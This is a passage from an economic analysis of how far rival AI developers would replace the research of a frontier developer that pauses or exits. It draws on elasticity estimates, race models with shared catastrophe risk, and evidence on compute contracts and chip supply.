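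With constant elasticities, by contrast, a larger withdrawal leads to slightly more replacement. Real buyers may respond weakly to a small price rise and strongly to a large one that makes an alternative worthwhile. But the near-zero figure applies only to coal. Gerarden and colleagues held the demand for electricity fixed, so other sources had to make up almost all the lost power. Under the high charge, coal-fired generation fell by 362 terawatt-hours and gas-fired generation rose by 328. The same simulation therefore shows almost no replacement of coal but almost complete replacement of electricity. Similarly, customers who lose D's model might turn to smaller models or ordinary software, which would replace some of what D sold but not its frontier research.

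Estimates of emissions differ for similar reasons. Erickson and Lazarus found that ending new federal leases would cut world emissions by 280 million tons a year by 2030. An earlier Stockholm Environment Institute analysis of much the same policy had put the cut at more than 100 million tons. *Supply-Side Reforms to Oil and Gas Production on Federal Lands* (Prest 2022), which models oil and gas but not a ban on coal leases, puts the worldwide cut at 85 to 147 million tons a year. But an oil industry study found that a leasing ban would raise American emissions, because power stations would go back to coal. Prest found this surprising, since the government's energy statisticians had used the same model to study lower oil and gas supply and got a different result. These totals cover different fuels, places and periods, so one cannot infer a replacement rate from any of them.

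The effect of closing an oil field also depends on how dirty its oil is. A barrel from Canada's oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of emissions, compared with a market average of 520. If average oil replaces 57% of the lost output, closing an oil-sands field cuts emissions by about 350 kilograms per barrel. If the replacement oil is as dirty as the oil it replaces, the cut is only 280. If D is more careful than its rivals, its exit is more like closing one of the cleanest fields. Prest and colleagues found that closing a clean field could raise total emissions, but generally only when other producers replaced more than 75% of its oil and their oil was much dirtier.

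These are long-run estimates. Prest and colleagues left out studies of very short-run responses because over a few months both elasticities tend to be small, often close to zero. The replacement rate depends on the ratio between them, so it can be well above zero even when both are small. If rivals and buyers are equally slow to respond, the price rises more, and rivals still replace about half of D's lost output. The rate will be low in the first months after D stops only if D's rivals are slower to expand than its customers are to cut back.

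### How well the models fit AI

AI developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and customers pay more for tokens from a better model. In the model of demand in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), the price of a token falls as more tokens are sold and rises with the quality of the AI model, though each further improvement usually raises the price by less.

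If D left the market, A, B and C could replace all of D's token sales by running more copies of their existing models, which would bring nobody closer to a more capable model. But if D had the best model, some customers would be willing to pay for quality that nobody offered any more. The first rival to reach D's level could charge them for it, which gives rivals a reason to do more research.

*State of AI* (2026) studied usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects apps to many companies' models, and concluded that overall demand for tokens is inelastic. Some users, such as hobbyists, care a great deal about cost, while others pay for expensive models because these save far more than they cost. If the demand elasticity were 0.3, the first table above implies that D's rivals would replace 59% to 90% of its sales. But the study's conclusion rests partly on heavy use of expensive models, which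 are often also better. The same customers might react more strongly if a model's price rose but its quality didn't. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that some new models had expanded the market while others mainly took users from existing ones, so buyers may also give up some uses altogether when a model disappears.

Rapidly falling prices make the effect of an exit hard to see. Du estimates that the price of cheap models halves about every 1.1 years. At that rate, less than four months of decline would cancel the 21% rise in the running example. Customers would see prices fall more slowly for a while. Even if prices never rose, they would be higher than without the exit, and rivals would respond to that difference.

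Knowledge is harder to fit into the models than prices are. If D stops, A, B and C can still make the discoveries that D would have made, whereas competitors can't pump the oil left in a closed field. If A, B and C would have made half of those discoveries within the same year anyway, only the other half is lost, which is less than D's share of research compute suggests.

The elasticity formula ignores what rivals learn from D. Suppose they raise their research compute from 300 to 330 units after D stops, but each unit achieves 5% less because they no longer see D's results. Their research is then worth about 314 of the old units, so they have replaced about 14% of D's 100 units rather than 30%. The 5% loss cancels much of their expansion because it applies to all 330 units.

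The most serious mismatch is that developers do research less for today's price than for a future prize, such as being the first to sell a system that can do most office work. Suppose today's products account for a tenth of what a rival expects to earn from its research, and the prize accounts for the rest. If D's exit raises today's price by 21% and doesn't change the prize, the expected return to research rises by about 2%. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, A, B and C would do about 1% more research and replace only 3% of D's.

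But with D gone, each rival's chance of winning might rise from a quarter to a third. The expected return would then rise by about 32%, and with the same elasticity the rivals would replace about 45% of D's research. This estimate assumes that rivals would respond to better odds as they would to a higher price, but a company in a race may spend less when a competitor drops out.

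## What race models predict about rivals' effort

In a race, unlike an ordinary market, the reward goes to whoever is ahead, so losing a competitor has two effects. If D drops out, A is more likely to win, which makes competing more worthwhile, but A also needs less effort to stay ahead. If A and D were the only developers, A would be certain to win once D left. More spending would then only bring the prize sooner, so A might well slow down.

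Economists call two companies' efforts strategic substitutes if one company speeds up when the other slows down, and strategic complements if it slows down too. If D exits, the replacement rate is positive when efforts are substitutes and negative when they are complements.

### Two patent races with opposite results

Economists first modelled races of this kind for patents, where the first company to make a discovery takes the whole reward. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each company chooses how much to invest and pays it all at the start. The more it invests, the more likely it is to succeed in any given month. Loury found that each company invests less as rivals are added. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde reached the opposite result in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980) by changing when the companies pay. In their model, each company spends a steady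 amount each month until one of them wins, and that amount rises as rivals are added.

Let h be a company's monthly rate of success and a the combined rate of its rivals. Leaving out the discount for later rewards, the company's expected profit is:

paying at the start: prize × h ÷ (h + a) − total cost

paying monthly: prize × h ÷ (h + a) − monthly cost ÷ (h + a)

In both lines, h ÷ (h + a) is the company's chance of winning. The race lasts 1 ÷ (h + a) months on average, so a company that pays monthly spends less in total when its rivals are fast.

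In the running example, suppose a company must quadruple its spending to double its rate of success, and each of the four companies spends 100 before D leaves.

| When companies pay | A, B and C each spend after D leaves | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 118.5 | 56% |
| Monthly, until somebody wins | 87.1 | −39% |

If companies pay at the start, D's exit makes each unit of spending more likely to pay off, so A, B and C invest more. If they pay monthly, the race lasts longer without D, so a high rate of spending costs more in total. A company that fails to win this month also has a better chance of winning later.

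AI developers spend in both ways. A long-term compute contract that the buyer must pay for whether or not it uses the compute resembles the investment in Loury's model, while salaries and short-term chip rentals resemble the monthly spending in Lee and Wilde's. D's exit can't change the contracts that A, B and C have already signed, so these developers could cut optional spending in the first months and still sign larger contracts later. The replacement rate would then start below zero and rise above it.

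### A race in which everyone shares the danger

In a patent race, the worst that can happen to a company is that it loses its money. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a catastrophe that would ruin every developer. His three developers are entering a takeoff period, which runs from the first model that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each has its own compute, which doubles every six months. Each chooses once what share to put into capability research, puts 5% into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A developer's payoff is:

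payoff = chance that no developer causes a catastrophe × discount for late arrival × (prize × chance of winning + own value)

The prize is commercial leadership, and a developer's own value is what it would be worth even if a rival won the prize. When all three developers do the same amount of research, each accounts for a third of the danger. Each month of head start raises a developer's odds of beating a given rival by about 8%. A developer that arrives a year before two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

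A developer that speeds up gets all the benefit of its better odds of winning but bears only part of the added danger. In Gan's baseline, each of the three developers would accept another month's delay only if it raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least about 8% in relative terms. If a single rule set the pace for all three, a relative gain of 0.25% would be enough to make the delay worthwhile for them.

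Gan then holds one developer at a lower research share and works out how its two rivals respond. The replacement rates in this table follow from his results when all three developers have equal compute.

| Research share at the developer that slows | Research share at each rival | Replacement rate | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 50% | – | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | −20% | 68% |
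| 5% | 44% | −27% | 65% |
| 0.06% | 35% | −60% | 57% |

The 0.06% in the last row is the share that would maximize the developers' joint profits if all three adopted it. When only one does, it cuts its research by about 50 percentage points and each of its two rivals cuts theirs by 15, so the total falls by 80. Even so, the rivals finish the takeoff period only about two months later, according to Gan's formula for arrival dates. If all three adopted the 0.06% share, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

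The rivals slow down because they have more to lose. In the baseline, each developer's own value is 1, the prize is worth 3, and each has a one-in-three chance of winning it. Each developer's expected stake is therefore 2, its own value plus a third of the prize. One month of head start is worth 0.05, or 2.5% of that stake. When one developer almost stops, each rival's chance rises to nearly a half and its stake to nearly 2.5. A month of head start is then worth slightly more, about 0.056, but only about 2.25% of the stake. Since a catastrophe would destroy the whole stake, speed becomes less attractive relative to the danger.

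A smaller prize reverses this result. Gan shows that when one of N developers slows slightly, its rivals also slow if:

prize ÷ own value > N × (N − 2)

If the ratio is below the boundary, the other developers speed up. For two developers the boundary is zero, so the rival always slows down. For three it is 3, the same as the baseline value, so a very small slowdown would produce no response. For four it is 8.

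When a developer stops almost completely, the boundary in Gan's payoff formula becomes N² − 3N + 1, which is 1 for three developers and 5 for four. So when D stops in the running example, A, B and C slow down only if the prize is worth more than five times what each would keep without it.

With the baseline prize, A, B and C would speed up. In a variant where the danger from each developer's frontier doesn't depend on how many developers there are, Gan's formula implies that each of four equal developers puts about 44% of its compute into research. When one leaves, the other three raise their shares to 50%, a replacement rate of about 40%. If another then leaves, with the prize and the danger unchanged, the last two cut theirs to 35%, a rate of −60%.

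These results depend heavily on assumptions. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff period from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the importance of a head start so that three developers would each put half their compute into research. His developers also choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot wait to see whether D speeds up again. D would gain by doing so, and rivals who expected it would have less reason to slow down. The model also leaves out developers' revenue from customers during the race. The most important assumption is that compute can't move between developers. D's spare chips serve D's own customers, which fits a slowdown much better than an exit.

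### When rivals share out what D leaves

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources. Each company divides its share between safety and speed, which raises its chance of building artificial general intelligence first. The fewer companies share the pool, the less of it goes into speed in total.

Suppose developers A, B, C and D each have 100 units of resources and spend 60 of them on speed. D leaves, the others divide its 100 units, and each now spends 55% of its larger allocation on speed. Total spending on speed falls from 240 units to 220. The rivals have taken over all of D's resources but replaced only 40 of the 60 units it spent on speed, or 67%. If they cut the share to 45%, the total would fall to 180 and they would have replaced none of D's spending on speed. These percentages are invented, but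 the finding that a less divided industry puts less into speed implies that rivals would replace less than 100% of what the departing developer spent on it.

In Gan's model, developers keep their compute when the number of competitors changes, whereas in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model they draw on a shared pool. A developer that stops but lets nobody else use its chips is therefore closer to Gan's case, while one that closes and sells them is closer to the shared pool.

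In the shared-pool model, more resources per company always bring artificial general intelligence sooner but don't always make it more dangerous. With few companies, each would expect to gain from developing it. Above a critical number, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off, because a rival's catastrophe would ruin them anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the authors work, explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few companies, because the companies can use them to increase both speed and safety. If D's exit left only a few developers, its chips could speed them up and still reduce the danger.

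UChicago Harris reports that if one company convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too. D might therefore slow its rivals by staying in the race and visibly spending less on speed. If D left the race instead, it might help them by freeing up chips they could use.

*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) predicts an effect in the opposite direction. In its model, the danger requires at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless, so D's exit would make A, B and C more reckless. The most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of activity can persist, so the departure of a careful developer would leave the main source of the problem in place. Polborn helped write both papers, so their disagreement is a good reason not to rely on any one model for the direction of the effect.

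### When a rival would stop too

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when such preferences would be enough to end a race between two companies.

Both companies advance at the same speed until they stop, and neither can restart. Each one's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Pushing the frontier further risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits, and this risk disappears once both have stopped. Early on, the profit from going further outweighs the risk, so a company carries on even after its rival has stopped. Later it reaches a point where it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If each can see immediately what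 the other does, neither goes beyond that point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop as well.

An exit before that point can make the rival stop sooner, though not immediately. With the numbers from one of the paper's examples, two companies that are level would both stop at a capability of about 3.5 units. A company whose rival had made no progress would stop at about 1.9, because it has less to gain from pulling further ahead. D could therefore lower the capability that a rival eventually reaches, even if the rival continued at full speed for some time after D left.

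Stopping is much less attractive when the rival is slow to find out about it. The company that stops falls behind while its rival keeps advancing, and it still faces the danger. If the delay is long enough, both companies can rationally continue until disaster strikes. If each suspects strongly enough that the other would never stop, racing to disaster is the only outcome. When trust is moderate, detecting a stop faster can make matters worse, because each company can wait to see the other stop first.

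In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, companies can change speed at any time and restart after a pause. Safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate, and danger arises when the best model gets ahead of them. The outcome depends on how the danger compares with the profit from advancing:

- When the danger is low, the companies race, and they cannot keep to the pace of safety indefinitely.
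- At intermediate levels, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
- When the danger is high, they can keep pace with safety, and racing under all circumstances no longer makes sense.

In the intermediate case, slowing down benefits the leader only if it changes what happens later. In one example, the leader waits on the safety line while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe, but if it would race regardless, the leader does about 1.5% worse by waiting than by racing from the start.

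The follower races at full speed until it catches up, whether or not the leader pauses, so the pause adds nothing to its effort. The replacement rate for effort is zero while the follower is behind, and becomes negative if the follower slows down once it catches up.

Companies usually see a rival's new model only when it is released, although the rival may have been using it internally for months. Fudenberg and Koh find that this delay makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can speed up in secret and build a lasting lead before anyone responds. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to report on internal progress. If D paused, such evaluators could show A, B and C that it had stopped.

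An exit is easier to observe than a pause, since staff leave and chips go to new owners. But a developer that has closed can no longer threaten to race again if its rivals do. In one version of the model, that threat restrains both companies. With D gone, A, B and C could still restrain one another in this way, but if only one rival remained, only its own fear of disaster would slow it down.

### How long a leader can wait

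A leader that pauses has a limited time before a follower passes it. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that time for two countries, but the same reasoning applies to companies. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. At first, 81% of its progress comes from learning. As it gets closer to the paused leader, it has less left to learn and slows down.

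In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. If the leader had carried on and the follower had kept pace, the follower would have reached that capability in about six months. The leader's pause therefore slows the follower even though the follower works as hard as before, so the replacement rate for capability is negative.

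A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in only 4.4 months. This estimate is probably the better guide for frontier developers with similar resources. D could pause for six weeks and still be ahead, but after a year it would probably have lost its lead and any influence the lead gave it over its rivals.

Slowing down would preserve the lead much longer than halting. In the original example, a leader that put only 0.86% of its compute into capability research would never fall behind. But this assumes that the follower's research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed when the two are compared at the same capability and date. A developer with equally capable rivals would need to put a far larger share of its compute into capability research.

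The size of the lead also affects whether rivals want to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two countries that each either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. A country well ahead may pause because it expects to win anyway, but the one behind may keep racing because it sees a chance to overtake. If both consider catastrophe bad enough, both pause. In some cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and only a credible pause can move them out of a race.

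If both would race whatever the other did, a leader that pauses may be overtaken, but the replacement rate for effort is still zero.

### What decides the sign

In Gan's model, a very large prize makes every developer race harder from the start, but it also makes the remaining developers more cautious when D leaves, because each then has a better chance of winning a prize that a catastrophe would destroy. People often argue the opposite, that rivals would rush to fill D's place because the winner will take nearly everything. In the model, rivals are more likely to speed up after D leaves if the losers keep valuable businesses. With four developers, however, the prize has to be very large before D's exit slows the others down.

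Rivals will only be this cautious if they believe in the danger. A developer that considers catastrophe impossible has no reason to protect its better odds by going slowly, so it behaves more like a company in a patent race. D's reason for stopping can change its rivals' effort directly if it convinces them that the danger is real. If they think D is mistaken, or suspect that it is still working in secret, they have much less reason to slow down.

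The size of D's lead also matters. If D is well ahead, its rivals may already be working at full speed to catch up, in which case its exit can't make them work harder. If D is level with them, they can pull ahead almost at once, so D has little time to persuade them to slow down.

Even rivals who want to slow down may do more research in total if they acquire D's chips. In Gan's case of three developers, suppose each has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for research. D exits, and the other two cut research to 35% of their compute, including any chips they take over.

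| D's compute taken over by the two rivals | Rivals' total research compute (100 before D's exit) | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | −60% |
| 60 | 91 | −18% |
| 100 | 105 | 10% |

The replacement rate becomes positive once the rivals take over about 86 of D's 100 units. If A, B and C instead raced harder in response to D's exit, as they do in the four-developer case, the rate would be positive before they acquired any chips, and each chip they acquired would raise it further.

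## Compute: could rivals get and use the chips?

Rivals that want D's chips usually have to get them from a cloud company, not from D. Cloud companies rent out computing power in their data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. What a cloud company does with D's chips depends on its contract with D, who else wants them, and whether the cloud company develops its own AI models.

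### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In a related analysis, Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' combined share at just over 5%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it. To compare different chips, Epoch converts them into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could in theory do the same number of calculations per second.

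| Developer | Best estimate (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A memo from OpenAI to its investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
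| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Known data centres |

OpenAI's figure is well supported, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) arrives at almost the same number from the company's reported spending on cloud services. Anthropic's figure is less well supported. OpenAI's memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Cheaper chips, or growth late in the year, could explain the difference. For Google and Meta, Epoch has to estimate how a far larger stock of chips is divided among frontier AI, advertising, other products and, at Google, cloud customers.

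The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that between 12 and 16 million were running worldwide, so the five used between 38% and 51% of the total. Much of the rest probably went to smaller AI companies, freely downloadable models, and systems that recommend videos or advertisements. A frontier developer with enough money can outbid the companies using those chips, so it could expand even if D's chips never came onto the market.

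OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Anthropic uses a larger share for research. According to figures from Tom's Hardware, training, research and internal use made up at least 51% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later. If the share was around 60% at the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 0.7 million H100 equivalents for this work, compared with about 0.9 million at OpenAI. That gap is well within the estimates' margin of error, so Anthropic's exit could remove nearly as much research compute as OpenAI's, even though Anthropic has less compute in total.

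A developer doesn't control all the chips that run its models. Microsoft has sold access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and Epoch thinks the chips it uses for this could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own compute. OpenAI can't move those chips to research, and if OpenAI closed, Microsoft would decide what to do with them.

### What a pause releases

A developer that pauses research can use the spare chips to serve customers. Anthropic could do this easily because it has a shared pool of chips and unmet demand. Rivals would gain little and might lose some customers to the pausing developer's better service.

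Rivals could still gain research compute in two ways. D would probably stop renting extra short-term compute, and rivals could rent it instead. If D also won customers from A, B and C, those developers could move some of their own chips from serving to research. Suppose rivals rent 15 units that D gives up and use them for research, and also move 10 of their own units to research after D takes over the customers who had used them. They would then have replaced 25 of D's 100 units, even though D had kept nearly all its chips. The second gain would be smaller if other customers were waiting for service, because they would soon fill the 10 units.

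The longer a pause lasts, the more it costs a developer to keep spare chips. If the developer can't use all its capacity to serve customers, it has to either pay for idle chips or let someone else use them. SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI (now SpaceXAI), faced that choice in 2026. It rented chips to a direct competitor while continuing to develop its own models.

### What an exit releases

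A developer that exits can sell or rent out any chips it owns. Renting them where they stand is faster, because the customer doesn't need to find another building with enough power. But most frontier developers either rent chips or use those of a parent company. If Meta closed its frontier lab, it would keep the chips and could use them to rank posts and advertisements. Google could use DeepMind's chips for its other products or rent them to DeepMind's competitors.

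If a developer rents its chips, whether rivals could get them depends mostly on its contracts. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic committed in its amended prospectus to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. It owes the money only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. The table combines these minimums with the contract terms that Tom's Hardware lists. The last column is an inference from who already uses each supplier's chips.

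| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | When Anthropic can leave | Who might use the chips next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | If Google seriously breaches the contract | Google DeepMind or cloud customers |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract | OpenAI, other cloud customers or Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | If Microsoft seriously breaches the contract or fails to deliver | Microsoft, OpenAI or other cloud customers |
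| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Only on default | Developers able to use Google's chips |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 | SpaceXAI, Google or smaller developers |

If D's contract allows it to sublet its chips, D can refuse to rent them to its least careful competitors. If the contract forbids subletting, D needs the supplier's consent. The supplier might agree to end the contract early and rent the chips to someone else, particularly if rents have risen since D signed.

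D could also keep the chips from rivals by continuing to pay for them and leaving them idle, but few developers could afford this for long. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in mid-2026, and an exiting developer's revenue would shrink as its models went out of date. Once D could no longer pay, its suppliers would look for new tenants. In an American bankruptcy, D could usually abandon its contracts, and the suppliers would keep the chips and have a claim for their losses.

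Lenders would also press for a quick transfer. Forkast describes an arrangement in which a separate company buys chips designed by Google and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom's credit backs the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom would have a strong reason to find another user before it had to cover the loss.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, compete with it, buy its products and own part of it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). As shareholders, they would lose money if Anthropic closed, so they have a reason to oppose its closing. But if it did close, Google could give the returned chips to its own laboratory without outbidding anyone.

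Chips in the United States would probably stay there. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could use existing export controls to stop a frontier company from moving its chips abroad. The paper is about companies that want to relocate, but the same controls would apply to a liquidator selling a million chips to a foreign developer. They would not by themselves stop a foreign developer from renting the chips remotely.

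### What happened to xAI's spare chips

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built to train Grok. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would get more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity within the month. Colossus 1 held roughly half the compute xAI was using at the end of 2025. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, was calling Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal.

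Fortune (2026) reported that by July, SpaceX had also agreed to rent about 325,000 chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and about 110,000 to Google for $920 million. Reflection, a start-up that builds freely downloadable models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for compute, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). By October, Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) described SpaceX's AI business as closer to a cloud provider's than to an AI laboratory's.

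So spare capacity can reach a competitor within weeks, even when the two companies' leaders dislike each other. But xAI had not stopped developing models. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reports Musk's statement that xAI had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2, before he agreed to the lease. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in the same piece, the company was training Grok 5 there. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, nevertheless called the lease "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. If the lease barely reduced xAI's research, W was close to zero, and the lease simply gave Anthropic more compute. The case is good evidence of how fast chips can move, but it can't provide a replacement rate.

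The leases also show that other frontier developers are likely to want a departing developer's chips. At full delivery, Anthropic and Google will account for about 96% of the payments under the three customers' reported deals. A company with several hundred thousand advanced chips to rent out got most of its business from frontier developers, even though they use at most about half of the world's AI compute.

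Google took the capacity even though its parent company owns more AI compute than any other company. It told The Next Web that it needed temporary capacity because demand for Gemini Enterprise, its business product, had exceeded its expectations. So even the largest owner of chips may want more at short notice.

A developer can lose leased chips almost as quickly as it got them, because SpaceX can end Anthropic's lease with 90 days' notice, just as Anthropic can. Musk has claimed a right to take back the compute if a customer's AI harms humanity. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move from Colossus would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or two and a half to four months' rent under the original deal. A rival that used rented chips to replace D's research might have to give them up just as it had adapted its work to them.

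### Chips that rivals can't easily use

Colossus 1 combined several generations of Nvidia chips, which made it too inefficient to train Grok, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. In a large training run, thousands of chips each do part of a calculation and then exchange results. Faster chips must wait for slower ones, and slow connections between chips delay the whole run. A finished model needs far fewer chips to answer a customer, so a company can run many copies on separate groups of chips, even in different cities.

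The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic planned to use its new capacity mainly to serve subscribers. That can still help research by freeing other chips. If A moves 30 units' worth of customers onto D's old chips, it frees 30 units of its own, which may be newer and better connected. The benefit to research disappears only if A was turning away customers and uses the extra capacity to serve them.

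Even within research, only part of the work needs large connected clusters. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments and other research, not for the final training runs of its models. Many of these experiments can run on smaller groups of chips.

Software is a more serious obstacle. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, which other developers also know how to use. But around half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, measured by power, was probably Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs. One Amazon site in Indiana held about 700,000 of them, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s and roughly 40% of all the compute Anthropic used. A developer that had written its training software for Nvidia chips would need to adapt that software to use the site well.

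Anthropic says it took years of significant investment to build the software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A rival that rented Anthropic's chips wouldn't get this software unless it also bought the code or hired the people who wrote it. Google wouldn't have this problem with the chips it designed itself. All else equal, more rivals could immediately use the chips freed up by OpenAI's exit than those freed up by Anthropic's, because many of Anthropic's chips suit only a few rivals.

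### From chips to a replacement rate

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of an exiting developer's research compute its rivals could replace with its existing chips:

replacement rate = share of D's chips that rivals get × share of those chips they use for research ÷ D's own research share

D's total compute cancels out, so the wide error range for Anthropic's total matters less than one might expect. Suppose Anthropic exits after using 60% of its compute for research, and the other frontier developers put half of what they gain into research, as OpenAI did in 2025.

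The share of chips that frontier rivals would get is the hardest thing to estimate. If Anthropic's chips went to other users in proportion to what each already had, the other four developers in Epoch's table would get about a third, assuming 16 million H100 equivalents were running. If the chips went to customers like SpaceX's, frontier developers would get about 96%.

| Who gets Anthropic's chips | Share going to frontier rivals | Replacement rate for research compute |
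|---|---|---|
| All other users, in proportion to current use | 33% | 28% |
| Customers like SpaceX's | 96% | 80% |
| Customers like SpaceX's, but a quarter of the chips are unusable for a time | 72% | 60% |

The proportional case is probably too low. Frontier developers were growing faster than other users in 2026, and large blocks of advanced chips suit them better than they suit most companies. But a rate of 80% relies on one supplier's customers and on rivals learning to use every type of chip. A range of about 50% to 70% within a year of an exit seems reasonable, with much less in the first month or two. If D instead paused for the same length of time and kept its chips, a figure below 25% would be more plausible.

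These estimates cover only the chips D already has. Frontier developers expand so fast that those chips would soon be a small share of what D would have owned or rented. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If D would have grown at that rate, its rivals would also have to take over its future chip orders to keep replacing it, even if its old chips keep working.

| | At exit | One year later | Two years later |
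|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute D would have had | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Rate if rivals get all D's existing chips and none of its orders | 100% | 25% | 6% |
| Rate if rivals also get half its later orders | 100% | 63% | 53% |

So after the first year, what happens to chips not yet made matters more than what happens to the ones D leaves behind.

### Why new chips take so long

Making an AI chip involves several industries. A factory makes the processor on a disc of silicon. Memory makers supply stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant joins the stacks to the processor so closely that data can move between them very quickly. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the leading processors and does much of the packaging. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory.

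A shortage at any of these stages limits how many chips can be finished. If, within a year, factories could make 30% more processors and packaging plants could handle 15% more, but memory makers could supply only 5% more, the number of finished chips would rise by about 5%, however much developers were willing to pay. Packaging lines are generally quicker to add than chip factories, which take years to build and equip. A price rise in 2026 would therefore do little to speed up output from factories not yet started.

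Finished chips also have to reach a working data centre. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that installing its hardware took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch's estimates imply that between 4 and 8 million of them were not yet running.

At many sites, getting power takes longer than installing chips. On 18 June 2026, America's federal energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, IBTimes UK reports. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity that a company has under contract from capacity that has power and permits. Local opposition, grid connections and building work can all delay power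 and permits. A rival that takes over D's working data centre avoids all these delays, which makes the chips there more valuable than the same number of new chips in a warehouse.

Anthropic's contracts show how far ahead a developer has to plan. By October 2026, it had agreements for AMD chips that would start to arrive in 2027, and for Google-designed chips due between 2028 and 2031. Colossus 1, by contrast, already existed and was ready within a month. If D kept its chips from rivals, then for most of the first year A, B and C would have to rely on outbidding other users. They would get few additional new chips before the second or third year.

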